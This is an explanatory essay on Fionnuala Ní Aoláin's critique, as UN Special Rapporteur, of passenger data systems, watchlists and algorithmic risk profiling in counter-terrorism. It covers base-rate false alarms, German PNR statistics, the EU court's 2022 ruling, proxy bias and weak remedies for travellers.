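# Fionnuala Ní Aoláin on AI, prediction and algorithmic risk assessment in counter-terrorism

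## Who is Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, and which tools does she write about?

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin is an Irish human rights lawyer who served for six years as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on human rights while countering terrorism. Part of her work in that post was on the data systems governments use to try to find terrorists: watchlists of suspects, records of airline passengers, and software, some of it AI, that predicts who might be dangerous. She thinks states have adopted these systems in the name of an exceptional threat, with too little legal regulation and too little scrutiny of whether they help.

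Fionnuala Ní Aoláin is a professor of law at both the University of Minnesota and Queen's University Belfast. She was a UN Special Rapporteur from August 2017 to November 2023, according to *Professor Fionnuala Ní Aoláin elected to British Academy fellowship* in Irish Legal News. A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid outside expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of member states, appoints to report on one subject. *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a February 2025 review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the job as visiting countries, writing to governments about alleged violations, conducting studies, advocating publicly and giving technical advice.

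The advice is not binding, and the visits require an invitation from the government. In *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism*, Ní Aoláin (2017) says she wrote to 26 governments to request invitations. By late September 2017, seven had responded favourably, seven had acknowledged the letter, and twelve, including China, Egypt, India and Turkey, had not answered.

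In the post, she reviewed counter-terrorism legislation for 21 states and the European Union between 2021 and early 2023. She first dealt with passenger data four days before she took office, when she attended a consultation in Geneva on how to keep passenger-data laws compatible with human rights. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism had convened the consultation, and she advised on the Office's draft guidance. She later criticized the UN's work on passenger data.

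### The texts

Four of her UN texts matter most for this subject.

- September 2017: in her first report to the UN General Assembly, Ní Aoláin warned that emergency powers tend to become ordinary law.
- June 2021: Ní Aoláin (2021), in *Technology, Counterterrorism and Human Rights*, a speech in New York, told diplomats that predictive models take over the biases of the historical data behind them.
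- March 2023: Ní Aoláin (2023), in *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, gave the Human Rights Council her general case against the way states adopt security technology.
- October 2023: Ní Aoláin, in *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur*, examined the UN programme that helps states to collect passenger data, and goTravel, the software that comes with it.

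The March 2023 report has 59 numbered paragraphs, and only three (38 to 40) make up its section on AI. Most of the rest deals with biometrics (identification by fingerprints, faces and other bodily traits), drones and spyware. The October paper contains most of the technical argument. Adriana Edmeades Jones, Ní Aoláin's senior legal adviser, led its research and writing.

Ní Aoláin is now planning a book about her UN years with Anne Charbord, a French lawyer. It focuses on the violence of ISIS, the Syrian war and the people held in camps in north-eastern Syria, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Book to be 'insider account' of terror response* (October 2026). The description does not mention AI.

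### From a name on a list to a pattern in the data

The simplest tool is a name check. Advance passenger information, or API, consists of a traveller's name, date of birth, gender, nationality, passport-issuing country and flight details. Airlines typically capture it from the machine-readable strip in the passport. They send it to the authorities of the arrival country, either as one manifest for the whole flight shortly before departure or passenger by passenger at check-in. Officials then compare it with a watchlist of known or suspected terrorists. If a name matches, they can identify a suspect or refuse travel. The comparison itself creates no new suspicion, because somebody had already decided to put that name on the list.

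A passenger name record, or PNR, is the booking file. Airlines devised it to transfer passengers between carriers on journeys with several legs. It reveals far more than a passport because of what it holds, which is mainly information the traveller or a travel agent typed in: contact and billing details, the booking date, the itinerary, companions, seat, bags and even dietary preferences.

Ní Aoláin explains that its main use in counter-terrorism is also different. A national office called the passenger information unit receives the records and can check them all against risk indicators, which are traits or travel patterns the state has chosen as signs of possible danger. Under the European Union's 2016 directive on PNR, this assessment is meant to identify people who were previously "unsuspected of involvement in terrorist offences".

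A woman might fly abroad alone, on a ticket someone overseas paid for, while her family stays at home. If her name is on no list, the API check will find nothing, but the PNR profile may still flag her. Ní Aoláin says such a system might pick out facts such as money transfers from overseas and a mismatch between travel behaviour and family connections. She adds that the same facts can fit someone fleeing violence at home or hoping to claim asylum.

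With AI, officials no longer have to choose the indicators themselves. An algorithm finds which characteristics went with which outcomes in past records and assesses new people on that basis. Ní Aoláin writes that AI serves as a forecasting tool in counter-terrorism, drawing on criminal justice, travel, communications, social media and health data. States may use it to profile people, to identify places where crime or terrorism is likely, and to flag individuals as suspects or future reoffenders. These forecasts can lead to a search, an arrest or closer surveillance, though she says a forecast alone cannot justify any of them.

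In October 2023, machine learning was still only planned for goTravel, the UN's passenger software. Ní Aoláin reports that future versions were to support machine learning that would pick out "previously unidentified individuals of interest", and to take in data from ships, international high-speed trains and coaches. Much of her criticism of passenger profiling therefore applies to systems without AI.

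### How the Security Council widened the search

Between 2014 and 2019, the UN Security Council moved states from checking named suspects towards analysing every passenger. The shift began in September 2014 at a summit on foreign fighters in Syria and Iraq, where Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, cited an estimate that more than 13,000 people from over 80 countries had joined ISIS and the Al-Nusra Front. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014) reproduces the text of resolution 2178, in which the Council called on states to require advance passenger information (API) from airlines. The stated purpose was limited to detecting travel by individuals on the Council's Al-Qaida sanctions list.

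Ní Aoláin starts her history from that paragraph, which makes the later change look sharper than it was. Earlier in the same resolution, the Council encouraged states to use "evidence-based traveller risk assessment", including the analysis of travel data, provided that they did not profile people by discriminatory stereotypes. The resolution therefore already encouraged states to screen travellers who were on no list.

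PNR followed in July 2017, in a resolution on sanctions against ISIS and Al-Qaida. At a United Nations meeting that month, Japan's delegate described it as the first resolution to call on states to use and develop such data. Resolution 2396 then imposed obligations in December. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter in both 2014 and 2017, and its decisions under that chapter bind all member states. In 2014 it had only "called upon" them to collect API, but in resolution 2396 it "decided" that they should do so and that they "shall develop the capacity to collect, process, and analyse" PNR to prevent, detect and investigate terrorist offences and related travel. The resolution also required states to collect biometric data and, as the trade publication Identity Week reported, to develop watchlists.

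In the record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017), the American delegate explains that all countries would now use API, PNR and biometrics to identify the "known and previously unknown". Paragraph 4 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396 (2017)* is more cautious, referring to risk assessments for people whom states have "reasonable grounds to believe are terrorists". The resolution's paragraph on PNR, as Ní Aoláin quotes it, has no such threshold.

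In 2019, Resolution 2482 added organised crime. States were now to use the data to help officials find connections between criminals and terrorists, at home or across borders. Ní Aoláin sees this as a great loosening of the original purpose, which was to search for people on UN sanctions lists. She is right about the direction, although the Council had already gone beyond those lists in 2017. Airlines carried 2.3 billion passengers on scheduled flights in 2021, which gives an idea of how many people such a system can cover.

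She also points out that the Council required respect for international human rights law in all these resolutions and never explicitly demanded an open-ended worldwide system of collection. She argues that more targeted collection could meet even the 2019 purposes. If she is right, governments cannot simply claim that the Council left them no choice.

### Three trends

Ní Aoláin comes closest to a general theory of security technology in paragraph 12 of the March 2023 report, where she identifies three trends. First, states cite terrorism to justify adopting high-risk technologies, and the claim that the threat is exceptional then distorts the debate about the law. Second, states carry out no consistent human rights analysis when they develop, use or transfer the technology. Third, technology adopted as an exceptional measure in a narrow security setting moves into general use.

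Legislators write national security exemptions into laws on new technology, which is one sign of the exceptional claim at work. The most sensitive uses then escape the law that regulates the technology. Governments and UN bodies constantly mention human rights, but she calls these references "superficial and performative". Her example is Resolution 2396. With little outside consultation, the Security Council created a worldwide duty to collect biometric data. The UN then focused mainly on helping states collect data, when in her view it should have focused on agreeing on rules.

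Ní Aoláin's oldest theme is that exceptional powers drift into ordinary use. In 2017 she explained that a government facing a new crisis starts from the powers it took in the last one, without asking whether ordinary law would do. The new, stronger measures make the old ones look moderate, and the public gets used to both. In March 2023 she pointed to drones, which went from the battlefield to more than 1,000 American police departments, and to biometric checks at borders, which states justified by terrorism and came to use for controlling migration. She said in UN News' *Counter-terrorism 'rhetoric' used to justify rise of surveillance technology* that "exceptional justifications" often turn into "mundane regular use". The same happened with passenger data, as within five years the Council expanded its purposes from finding people on a sanctions list to fighting organised crime.

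However, she chose these examples and does not count the measures that stayed within their original limits or that governments withdrew. The cases show that drift happens and how, but not how often, so they do not establish her claim that exceptional methods "reliably" pass into ordinary law.

### A search for something undefined

States have never agreed on an international definition of terrorism. Ní Aoláin's "key point" is that this builds abuse into counter-terrorism, because each government defines the term to suit its own interests. Even the Council's definition of a foreign terrorist fighter, in resolution 2178, relies on the phrase "terrorist acts" without explaining it. The Council did promote a limited definition of terrorism in 2004, and Ní Aoláin has advocated a precise model text, but few states have adopted it.

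This affects every tool described above, because each searches for whatever the state means by terrorism. Where the law treats a journalist or an opposition leader as a terrorist, a watchlist check can work perfectly and still help the state persecute that person. The check shows which flight the person is on, and the PNR shows who paid and who is travelling with them. Ní Aoláin compares this with the way some governments have used Interpol's Red Notices, its international alerts for wanted people, to pursue dissidents abroad. The argument also applies to AI, because an algorithm that learns from a country's past terrorism cases will look for more people like those the country has prosecuted, whoever they were. Making the algorithm more accurate would not fix this problem and may make it worse.

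The objection also applies to ordinary powers of arrest, which a vague definition makes dangerous too. A government that intends abuse can misapply even a precise definition. The data systems have a wider reach because they cover every passenger, across borders and before the aircraft leaves.

Ní Aoláin does not oppose border checks as such. She acknowledges the threat of terrorism and the suffering of its victims, and writes that the security concerns of 2014 "should not be minimized". In her 2021 speech she asked her audience to accept two "almost contradictory things", that the technologies have real value and that they carry great risks. She calls the legitimate uses of API and PNR in criminal investigation and border management "self-evident", accepts that coordinating them is a proper task for UN agencies, and agrees that preventing terrorism can justify limited interference with privacy.

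This is in some tension with the March 2023 report, in which Ní Aoláin listed "the collection of data in principle" among her concerns because PNR discloses so much about a person's life. She never says exactly how much collection would be acceptable. The October paper comes closest, by favoring targeted collection over collecting the records of everyone who flies.

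## Why does she say that a prediction cannot justify suspicion?

In many legal systems, police need reasonable suspicion to arrest someone. The European Court of Human Rights explained the standard in 1990 in *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. United Kingdom*, a case about arrests under anti-terrorism law in Northern Ireland. The standard requires facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. Two of the applicants had convictions for IRA-related terrorism. The Court held that convictions from seven years earlier could reinforce a suspicion but could not be the only basis for an arrest.

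Ní Aoláin takes a similar view of software. In March 2023 Ní Aoláin wrote that AI assessments alone "should not be the basis for reasonable suspicion", because they are inherently probabilistic. She gave no further argument for this in that report. Most of the reasoning came in October, when Ní Aoláin, in *Position Paper of the Special Rapporteur on the Promotion and Protection*, set out four concerns about using AI on passenger data:

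- AI needs vast quantities of personal data, which exposes many people to analysis, leaks and misuse.
- An AI score can lead the state to act against someone, although there is no evidence that such a score amounts to reasonable suspicion.
- The workings of the system are so complex that even technical experts often cannot follow them, which obstructs oversight and remedies.
- The system learns from historical records and repeats their biases.

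The first concern, privacy, would remain even if every prediction were correct, and it also applies to systems without AI. The other three relate directly to suspicion.

### Is all evidence not probabilistic?

The reason she gives in March, that predictions are uncertain, would also rule out suspicion based on any other evidence. Eyewitnesses make mistakes, informers lie and laboratories mix up samples, yet police may act on evidence from all three.

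Her argument is stronger if it rests on what the probability is about. A witness who saw a man hide a weapon has information about that man. A risk score reflects how often people with similar records turned out to be involved in wrongdoing, and it may contain nothing that distinguishes him from innocent people with the same score. The score may also concern something he has not done yet, whereas the usual ground for an arrest is an offence.

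This difference is one of degree, since a customs officer who stops a passenger because of a one-way ticket, a cash payment and no luggage is also reasoning from what past smugglers did. Ní Aoláin's word "alone" leaves room for a score to count as one reason among several, much as the Strasbourg court treated the old convictions. She does not say how much else the police would need, or whether a score that proved right half the time would be enough. A score for terrorism is very unlikely to be that accurate.

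### Why rare targets produce false alarms

The reason is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait being searched for. Suppose that 100 million passengers fly in a year and 100 of them are real targets. A system catches 90 of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These illustrative numbers favor the system.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
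| Everyone else | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million | 99,999,900 |

The chance that a flagged passenger is a real target is 90 ÷ (90 + 100,000), or about one in 1,100 (0.09%), even though the system correctly clears about 99.9% of innocent travellers. Catching all 100 targets would only raise the chance to about one in 1,000. For half the alarms to be true, the system could wrongly flag only 90 people out of 100 million.

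The flag still raises the passenger's chance of being a target about 900 times, from one in a million to about one in 1,100. That might justify an official spending two minutes on a second database, but it could not justify an arrest, since officials would have to arrest 1,100 people to find one target. The base-rate argument therefore supports Ní Aoláin most strongly on coercive measures and much less on a quick check that the passenger never notices.

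Ní Aoláin makes the point without a worked example, citing Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* for the claim that terrorism is extremely rare within any group, however narrowly the state defines it. She adds that there is too little data to train an algorithm properly. This is a separate problem, because the false alarms in the table would appear even with unlimited training data. Having too few past cases makes the system even worse, because it may learn features that a handful of attackers happened to have. She also expects terrorists to change their behaviour once they know what the state is looking for.

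She quotes Kathleen McKendrick's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a 2019 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, in support. McKendrick wrote that terrorists are so few that profiles based on broad characteristics are "of no predictive value". Ní Aoláin uses this sentence about broad profiles against algorithmic profiling in general. The quotation is accurate but gives a misleading impression of the paper, which largely argues for regulated use. McKendrick argued that predictive AI, under good rules, could help states protect the right to life and even make their measures more proportionate and less discriminatory.

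Under the EU's PNR directive, passenger systems are used against serious crime as well as terrorism, and drug couriers are surely much more common than terrorists. A system may work fairly well for finding couriers and still be useless for finding terrorists, so a single success rate for both would be little evidence of its value for counter-terrorism.

### The German figures

Ní Aoláin draws the wrong conclusion from her main statistic. She writes that the German government estimated a success rate of only 0.1% in identifying potential terrorists by algorithmic profiling. From this she concludes that 99.9% of all air travellers, about 170 million people a year, unnecessarily undergo enhanced border screening. But if 0.1% of flagged passengers were terrorists, then the system wrongly flagged 99.9% of those passengers, not 99.9% of all travellers.

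Her source, Moini's (2020) *Against Mass Surveillance of Air Passengers*, uses the number differently. The paper is about a campaign of lawsuits against the EU's passenger-data rules. Moini also calls 0.1% a "success rate", but then mentions the false positives "within the 0.1%", so it must be the share of all passengers whom the system flags. The system does not flag the remaining 169,830,000 people. Moini complains that the state processes their sensitive data for nothing, which is a real privacy objection. Ní Aoláin describes this processing as enhanced screening at the border, which Moini never alleged.

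Digitale Gesellschaft (2017), a Berlin digital-rights group, gave an older forecast that fits this reading. Commenting on the draft German law, it wrote that 0.07% of records would go on to investigators.

The newest actual results to compare with these forecasts are in the German federal government's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), its answer to parliamentary questions from the Left party. In 2025 the German system processed data on 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. Comparing the data with police databases produced 242,427 cases, and comparing it with patterns produced 4,615. Officials reviewed all of them and passed 100,406 on to the border police or customs. The system flagged about 0.14% of passengers, and about 0.06% remained after human review. Both shares are close to the old forecasts.

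So about 59% of the cases fell away on review. The early results were far worse:

- By April 2019, according to a press report cited in a Bundestag paper, 99.7% of the first 94,098 hits had proved unusable.
- *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022) gives discard rates of 98% for 2019, 93% for 2020 and 88% for 2021. Typical causes were similar names and missing dates of birth.
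- In 2022 officials passed on 87,845 of 441,608 hits, according to figures in a later Bundesregierung answer, which means that they discarded about 80%.

The apparent improvement may be partly due to a change in counting, since the recent answers count cases, which can each combine several hits. Nearly all of these errors come from matching names and documents, so they are poor evidence about prediction. They do support Ní Aoláin's warning that a 0.1% error rate in identifying named people would mean millions of mistakes worldwide. With 2.3 billion passengers, that rate would produce 2.3 million errors. She also knew of no formal review of goTravel's accuracy.

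The 4,615 pattern cases are the ones relevant to her argument, because a pattern picks out people who are on no list. They made up under 2% of all cases in 2025, or about one for every 38,000 passengers. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives a figure of 6,831 for 2024, so the number fell by about a third while passenger numbers rose by 15%. In October 2025 the authorities were running 83 patterns: 53 for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. The government does not say how many of them concern terrorism. The customs patterns probably have more to do with smuggling.

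The German patterns are much narrower than the system in the worked example. If a system flagged only one passenger in 38,000, then 100 million passengers would produce about 2,600 alarms. If 90 of those were real targets, about one alarm in 29 would be true, far better than one in 1,100. But such a narrow pattern would probably miss more targets, and Germany does not publish how many its patterns miss.

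It also does not publish what came of the pattern matches. For 2025 the Bundesregierung lists 12,819 measures against people, including 1,556 arrests and 458 refusals of entry. In every case, officers had met a passenger who was the person named in an existing police alert. The list shows that checking passengers against databases finds wanted people. It gives no separate results for patterns, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the 4,615 cases led to any terrorists.

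The German answers give some support to a claim for which Ní Aoláin offered little evidence. Writing about surveillance in general in March 2023, she said that risk assessments often rest on "poor or scant empirical evidence" and weak methods, but she cited no study for this. The footnote in the passage, to the UN report A/HRC/43/46, is for her adjacent remark that assumptions about risk are often discriminatory. The German answers cover one large, well-funded system, for which the government publishes the number of predictions but not whether they were right. The government has therefore not publicly shown that the patterns work, although this does not prove that they fail. Under the test of necessity, the state has the burden of showing that they work.

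### What the EU's highest court allows

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed many of these problems in June 2022, in case C-817/19. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian constitutional court asked whether the EU directive behind it was valid. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that much of what states were doing no longer complied with it.

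States may still collect PNR data on flights between the EU and other countries, and may still use profiles to look for people who are on no list. The conditions, partly from Ní Aoláin's summary, are these:

- States may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime.
- The criteria for flagging passengers must be fixed in advance and non-discriminatory, and officials must review them regularly to keep false positives down.
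- For flights within the EU, as the CJEU's *Nach Ansicht des Gerichtshofs erfordert die Achtung der Grundrechte eine Beschränkung* (2022) explains, a state may not cover every route unless it faces a real terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.
- Later use of the data for an investigation needs prior review by a court or similar body, and new circumstances or objective evidence that create a reasonable suspicion.

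The Court also ruled out self-learning systems, for two reasons. First, the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which rules out a system that changes its criteria or their weights without human review. Second, a human must check every match before the authorities act on it. If nobody can find out why the program flagged a passenger, the official cannot check the reason and the passenger cannot contest it. Given the false positives in 2018 and 2019, the Court made the suitability of the whole scheme depend on that human check.

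The German cases help show why this matters. An official can rule out a mistaken match with a wanted notice by comparing dates of birth, but when a passenger matches a pattern, there may be no second record to compare. The official can still check whether the passenger fits the pattern and whether there is an innocent explanation, but only if the pattern is known. If a model has derived the pattern from data, the official may be unable to make even these checks.

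Ní Aoláin summarises the ruling as a ban on "artificial intelligence or self-learning systems", but the Court's decision was narrower and concerned AI in systems that can change their own assessment process without human intervention. The ruling applies less clearly to a model that developers train once, freeze and submit to human review. Such a model might meet the requirement of fixed criteria but still be too opaque, unless an official could read it as easily as a short scorecard of weighted traits. Her general claim that AI is opaque does not hold for models that simple. Systems can also be opaque without AI. Germany, for example, publishes the number of its patterns and their starting dates, but not their criteria.

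The ruling binds only EU states, but Ní Aoláin treats it as a guide to what the right to privacy requires elsewhere. She finds it alarming that the UN promotes a form of data collection that is in key respects unlawful in the EU. The machine learning planned for goTravel would be a clear example if it changed its own criteria.

Compliance within the EU has been uneven. She cites the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, which concluded in December 2022 that processing in "many, if not most" member states probably broke the new limits. Germany has since made changes. In 2025 it deleted 585.5 million records after six months and kept 398,886 with the personal details masked. Of the 83 patterns active in October 2025, 66 were less than a year old, which is at least consistent with regular review. The change is less obvious for flights within the EU. The government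 says it selects routes by risk, but by the end of 2025 it was processing every route into Germany from another EU country, along with 235 outgoing ones. Unless Germany can point to a terrorist threat of the kind the Court described, this coverage seems too broad to count as selection.

### How bias enters without a field for race

A booking record has no field for race or religion, but other fields can stand in for them. A request for a halal or kosher meal suggests a religion, and regular trips to Lahore or Lagos suggest where a family comes from. Statisticians call such fields proxies. Deleting the protected trait from the data does not help if its proxies remain, because the algorithm can use them to reconstruct most of what was deleted.

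Ní Aoláin traces the bias to past policing. She writes that where the state has imprisoned a minority disproportionately, an AI system will treat membership of that minority as a sign of crime, even though the correlation may come only from unrepresentative data.

For example, suppose two groups of 10,000 travellers each include 100 smugglers. Officers search 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, choosing people at random within each, and find 20 smugglers in the first and 10 in the second. A developer trains a model on all 20,000 travellers and marks everyone who was not caught as innocent. In this data, the first group appears twice as likely to smuggle. If its members order a certain meal more often, the model associates the meal with smuggling. Officers then search more people who order it and find more smugglers among them, so the next round of data seems to confirm the model.

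Ní Aoláin calls this limitation unavoidable, which is too strong. In the example, officers found one smuggler per 100 searches in both groups. A developer who knew whom the officers had searched could see that the groups were equally risky and correct the model. Random searches would also produce the right data. But criminal justice records often show only whom the police caught, and terrorism is so rare that even random searches would find almost no terrorists.

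A defender of passenger profiling can also reply that analysing PNR data does not discriminate in itself. A rule that looks for a particular sequence of flights used by a trafficking ring may affect all groups alike, and it may be fairer than an officer who judges by appearance. This is correct, so not every profile is discriminatory. Most of Ní Aoláin's argument still holds, because she follows the UN human rights office in speaking of an inherent *risk*. Whether a given system discriminates depends on its criteria and on whom it flags. An auditor would have to compare the rate of false alarms between groups, which requires knowing the ethnicity or religion of at least a sample of passengers. The German answer for 2025 does not break down pattern matches by nationality, religion or origin, so the public cannot make even a rough comparison.

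## Why does she find remedies and accountability inadequate?

Ní Aoláin thinks few travellers whom a state wrongly flags can find out, put their case to someone independent and get the decision reversed in time for it to matter. Challenging a decision is difficult even with ordinary watchlists, which need no profiling. She also thinks the UN has given states passenger-data software without keeping any way to stop them from misusing it.

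### How a name gets on a watchlist

Statewatch, a civil liberties group, says people can be put on a list for many reasons, including a court case, a police investigation, an informant's word, a social media post or a tip from a foreign government. Some people are listed only because they share a suspect's name. Aswad Khan and his lawyers believe the US government put him on its terrorism watchlist and No Fly List after he refused to become an FBI informant. American border officers later detained and questioned visitors who knew him, including people he knew only casually through social media.

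Just Security, an American website on law and national security, published two critiques of watchlisting while Ní Aoláin was in office. The first, *The UN Security Council, Global Watch Lists, Biometrics* (2018), concerns resolution 2396, which requires states to keep watchlists and encourages them to share them. The article accepts such sharing in principle but objects that the Council assumed all states would collect names fairly, when many routinely label their critics terrorists. The Council also provided for money and expertise to help states collect data, but did not require anyone to monitor the effect on human rights. The article suggests states could at least publish data showing that they comply.

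Later events support the warning. In 2024 Niger's military government set up a database of people connected to terrorism or to other crimes against the country's "strategic interests". Statewatch reports that the government cited its UN obligations as one reason, and that nine politicians from the government it had overthrown then lost their nationality. India has used its own no-fly list to stop Kashmiri journalists from travelling.

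People on a watchlist can usually learn very little about their listing. In 2020 one American database held about 2.5 million people, almost all of them foreigners with few or no rights of redress. A federal court in Virginia held that the US system gave listed people too little opportunity to challenge their listing, but an appeals court reversed the decision. The Dutch justice minister admitted to parliament that a secret watchlist existed and that the Netherlands shared it with the United States. DutchNews' *Justice minister given Big Brother award over terror list errors* (2024) reports that people on it had to convince the authorities that they were innocent.

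States have a good reason to keep some of this evidence from suspects, because a terrorist who learns of the listing can change plans, but that does not justify withholding it from a judge.

### Who writes the standards

The second critique, *Looks Are Deceiving* (2022), examines a guide to watchlisting that the Global Counterterrorism Forum published in October 2021. The United States set up the Forum in 2011 so officials from member governments could agree on good practice. It is not a treaty body, and its guides are not binding.

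The Just Security article objects that the guide constantly mentions human rights but gives states almost no instructions. The guide does not explain how much evidence should justify a listing, even though "little more than a hunch" can be enough in this field. It advises states to "be sensitive" about children, but the article argues that listing anyone under 18 is not in the child's best interests. The article also argues that the guide's remedies are inadequate, and prefers a model rule from Ní Aoláin's predecessor that would give courts ultimate responsibility for making remedies effective.

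UN texts have repeatedly drawn on the Forum's guidance. An American diplomat said its good practices led to the Security Council's 2014 resolution on foreign fighters, and the Council cited the Forum's work in resolution 2396. Statewatch counted at least eleven Forum events on watchlisting between April 2018 and January 2020. The United States and two UN counter-terrorism bodies then led work on the 2021 guide, and within months the Council endorsed it in the preamble to another resolution. Governments can therefore develop a standard among themselves and later present it as the UN's, with little chance for parliaments or the public to object.

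This procedure is faster than negotiating a treaty, and officials who run watchlists know things that diplomats don't. A preamble also creates no legal duty. Just Security warns that states may take the guide to mean that their human rights obligations are optional, but it cites no state that has done so.

### One passenger's data in goTravel

The Netherlands developed goTravel as the Travel Information Portal and donated it to the UN in September 2018. Dutch officials still use a system with that name to process passenger data, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Air passenger travel information*. Other states receive goTravel free for two years, then pay a fee based on their means. Ní Aoláin reports that by October 2023, Norway and Botswana had fully adopted it and 65 more states were negotiating.

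Take again the woman who flies abroad alone on a ticket that someone overseas has paid for.

1. The airline sends her booking record (PNR) twice before departure. It sends her passport data (API) in one batch with everyone else's on the flight.
2. goTravel delivers the data to the passenger information units, in the country she is leaving as well as the one she is flying to.
3. Each unit can check her against watchlists and Interpol notices, and run her record against whatever risk indicators its government has chosen.
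4. If something matches, national officials decide what to do. The UN's guidance on the software sets no standard for when a follow-up is necessary or lawful.
5. The unit stores the record, by default for five years. After six months it is supposed to mask her name, address, contact details and payment information, but it can unmask them later.

The state controls every stage after the airline sends the passenger data. It need not tell the UN which indicators it uses, and no UN agency sees the data. A unit could flag everyone who had flown to a meeting of an exiled opposition party, and the UN would have no way of knowing. The software does not stop the unit from passing the results to another country. National law can change the storage period, and security depends on each state's own network. Ní Aoláin adds that a government can fall, and whoever seizes power also gets the passenger files.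 Soldiers had recently overthrown the government of Mali, one of the states waiting for goTravel.

States sign memoranda with the UN before they receive the software. These may contain promises about human rights, but Ní Aoláin says the UN cannot enforce them. She quotes the UN's own evaluators, who wrote in *Mid-Term Independent Joint Evaluation United Nations Countering Terrorist Travel Programme* (Allan, Khan and Cullis, 2023) that the programme "naturally" cannot enforce such commitments, and that political change or an economic downturn may affect whether states keep them. The programme's managers replied that they were "assessing how to monitor compliance post-deployment", so they apparently still had no settled method four years after the launch.

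Ní Aoláin complains that two of the agencies running the programme had hired the evaluators, Allan and colleagues, who then endorsed it "without reservation". Her point about the hiring is fair, but "without reservation" is an exaggeration, because the evaluators made six recommendations, including one for more training on human rights.

She also found no obvious way for the UN to withdraw the software from a state that abused it. After the free trial, a state only had to pay the fee to keep it.

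### Human rights "by design"

The UN replies that goTravel complies with human rights and privacy principles "by design". The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *CT Travel Programme Donors Forum* (2023) likewise describes the Office's work as helping states to use passenger data "while upholding human rights". The Office gives states guidance on legislation and model terms of reference for their passenger units. Ní Aoláin welcomes these but considers them too weak to restrain anyone.

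The masking and the default storage limit reduce what officials can casually look up about an old journey. But they do not protect a journalist whom the police arrest on landing, because the abuse happens while the data are recent and the name is still visible.

Ní Aoláin considers whether the UN could build in a stronger safeguard, a "kill switch" that would let it or another outside body block a suspicious request, such as one about a known dissident. She admits that this would be extremely complicated, since someone would have to decide in advance which passengers were at risk and how much risk should trigger a block. In a footnote, she also concedes that permanent monitoring is probably not an appropriate job for UN agencies, given their expertise, size and resources. Monitoring would also intrude on privacy, because the UN would need access to the travel records of millions of people.

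These concessions narrow her complaint, because she can't fairly blame the UN for failing to watch every search if she thinks it should not be watching. But the UN could do more without seeing any bookings. It could require states to report what kinds of indicators they use and how many people they flag, or make the licence after the two-year trial depend on independent national oversight.

States can also buy similar tools elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports' *Computer says no fly* describes four companies that sell passenger-profiling software. The chief data scientist of one of them, the Swiss firm Travizory, called the way its program reaches a decision "kind of a mystery". If the UN refuses goTravel to a government, that government may buy something worse, and the UN will have no influence over it. This weakens the argument that UN restrictions would protect travellers, but it doesn't address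 Ní Aoláin's other worry that the UN itself may share responsibility for the abuse.

### The right to leave and the right to enter

Passenger data allow a state to stop people before they set off. Ní Aoláin objects that this confuses the right to leave a country with the right to enter one. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own, but there is no matching right to enter a foreign country. So if the woman flies from State A to State B, State B may be entitled to turn her away when she lands, subject to its duties towards refugees. But either state may stop her from leaving State A only in exceptional circumstances, and State B's expectation that it will refuse her entry does not justify doing so.

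State B can reply that it is not keeping her in State A, since she may fly somewhere else. Airlines also routinely turn away passengers who lack a visa, often because the destination country would fine them for carrying such a person. If Ní Aoláin's principle is right, it casts doubt on much of ordinary border control as well as on the use of passenger data. The Covenant also allows states to restrict the right to leave by law where this is necessary for national security. Solid evidence that a passenger is planning an attack could meet that test, but a match with a pattern that mostly flags innocent people almost certainly could not.

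The objection is strongest for people who need asylum, because signs that someone is fleeing can match a state's risk indicators. At the border of State B, the woman could explain to an official why her papers are inconsistent or who paid for her ticket. Before departure, she may be able to explain this only to the authorities she is fleeing, and Ní Aoláin says this is why states must decide asylum claims after arrival. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism accepted much of the point in its 2020 handbook, which warns that denial of boarding "may put an individual at risk". The goTravel system adds another danger, because the country she is leaving also receives her data.

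It is less clear how often goTravel could lead to a refusal at the gate. With an interactive system, the airline can be told at check-in not to let someone board, but in October 2023 goTravel handled passport data only in batches. According to the UN's civil aviation agency, quoted in Statewatch's *Expanding travel surveillance*, a batch usually arrives when boarding closes, so officials can normally act only once the plane lands. Booking records arrive earlier and could still prompt a refusal. The risk of refusal will grow considerably if goTravel adds the interactive checks its developers had planned.

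### Four tests of a remedy

Ní Aoláin notes that international human rights bodies require a remedy to be prompt, practical, independent and accessible, and she lists the obstacles travellers face at borders. Suppose State B has told the airline not to let the woman board.

- Prompt: her flight leaves in an hour, and a court may need months. Compensation will not help much if she was trying to escape.
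- Practical: she has to know which state refused her and on what grounds, but the airline's staff may know only that they can't let her on. She may also need to correct data she has never seen. A Dutch activist, whom Lighthouse Reports does not name, discovered after a long series of information requests that his passenger records included flights he had never taken and left out others that he had.
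- Independent: a complaint to the unit that flagged her is not enough. She needs a court or a regulator that can overrule it.
- Accessible: she must find a lawyer in a foreign country, often in a foreign language and without legal aid, which many states do not give to foreigners.

Ní Aoláin acknowledges that states usually have some formal way to appeal a border decision. She also thinks State B would probably be legally responsible for the refusal even though it happened abroad. Statewatch is more pessimistic, arguing that states move their checks abroad partly to escape duties they would owe to someone on their territory, and that some states may give foreigners no right to see or correct their data.

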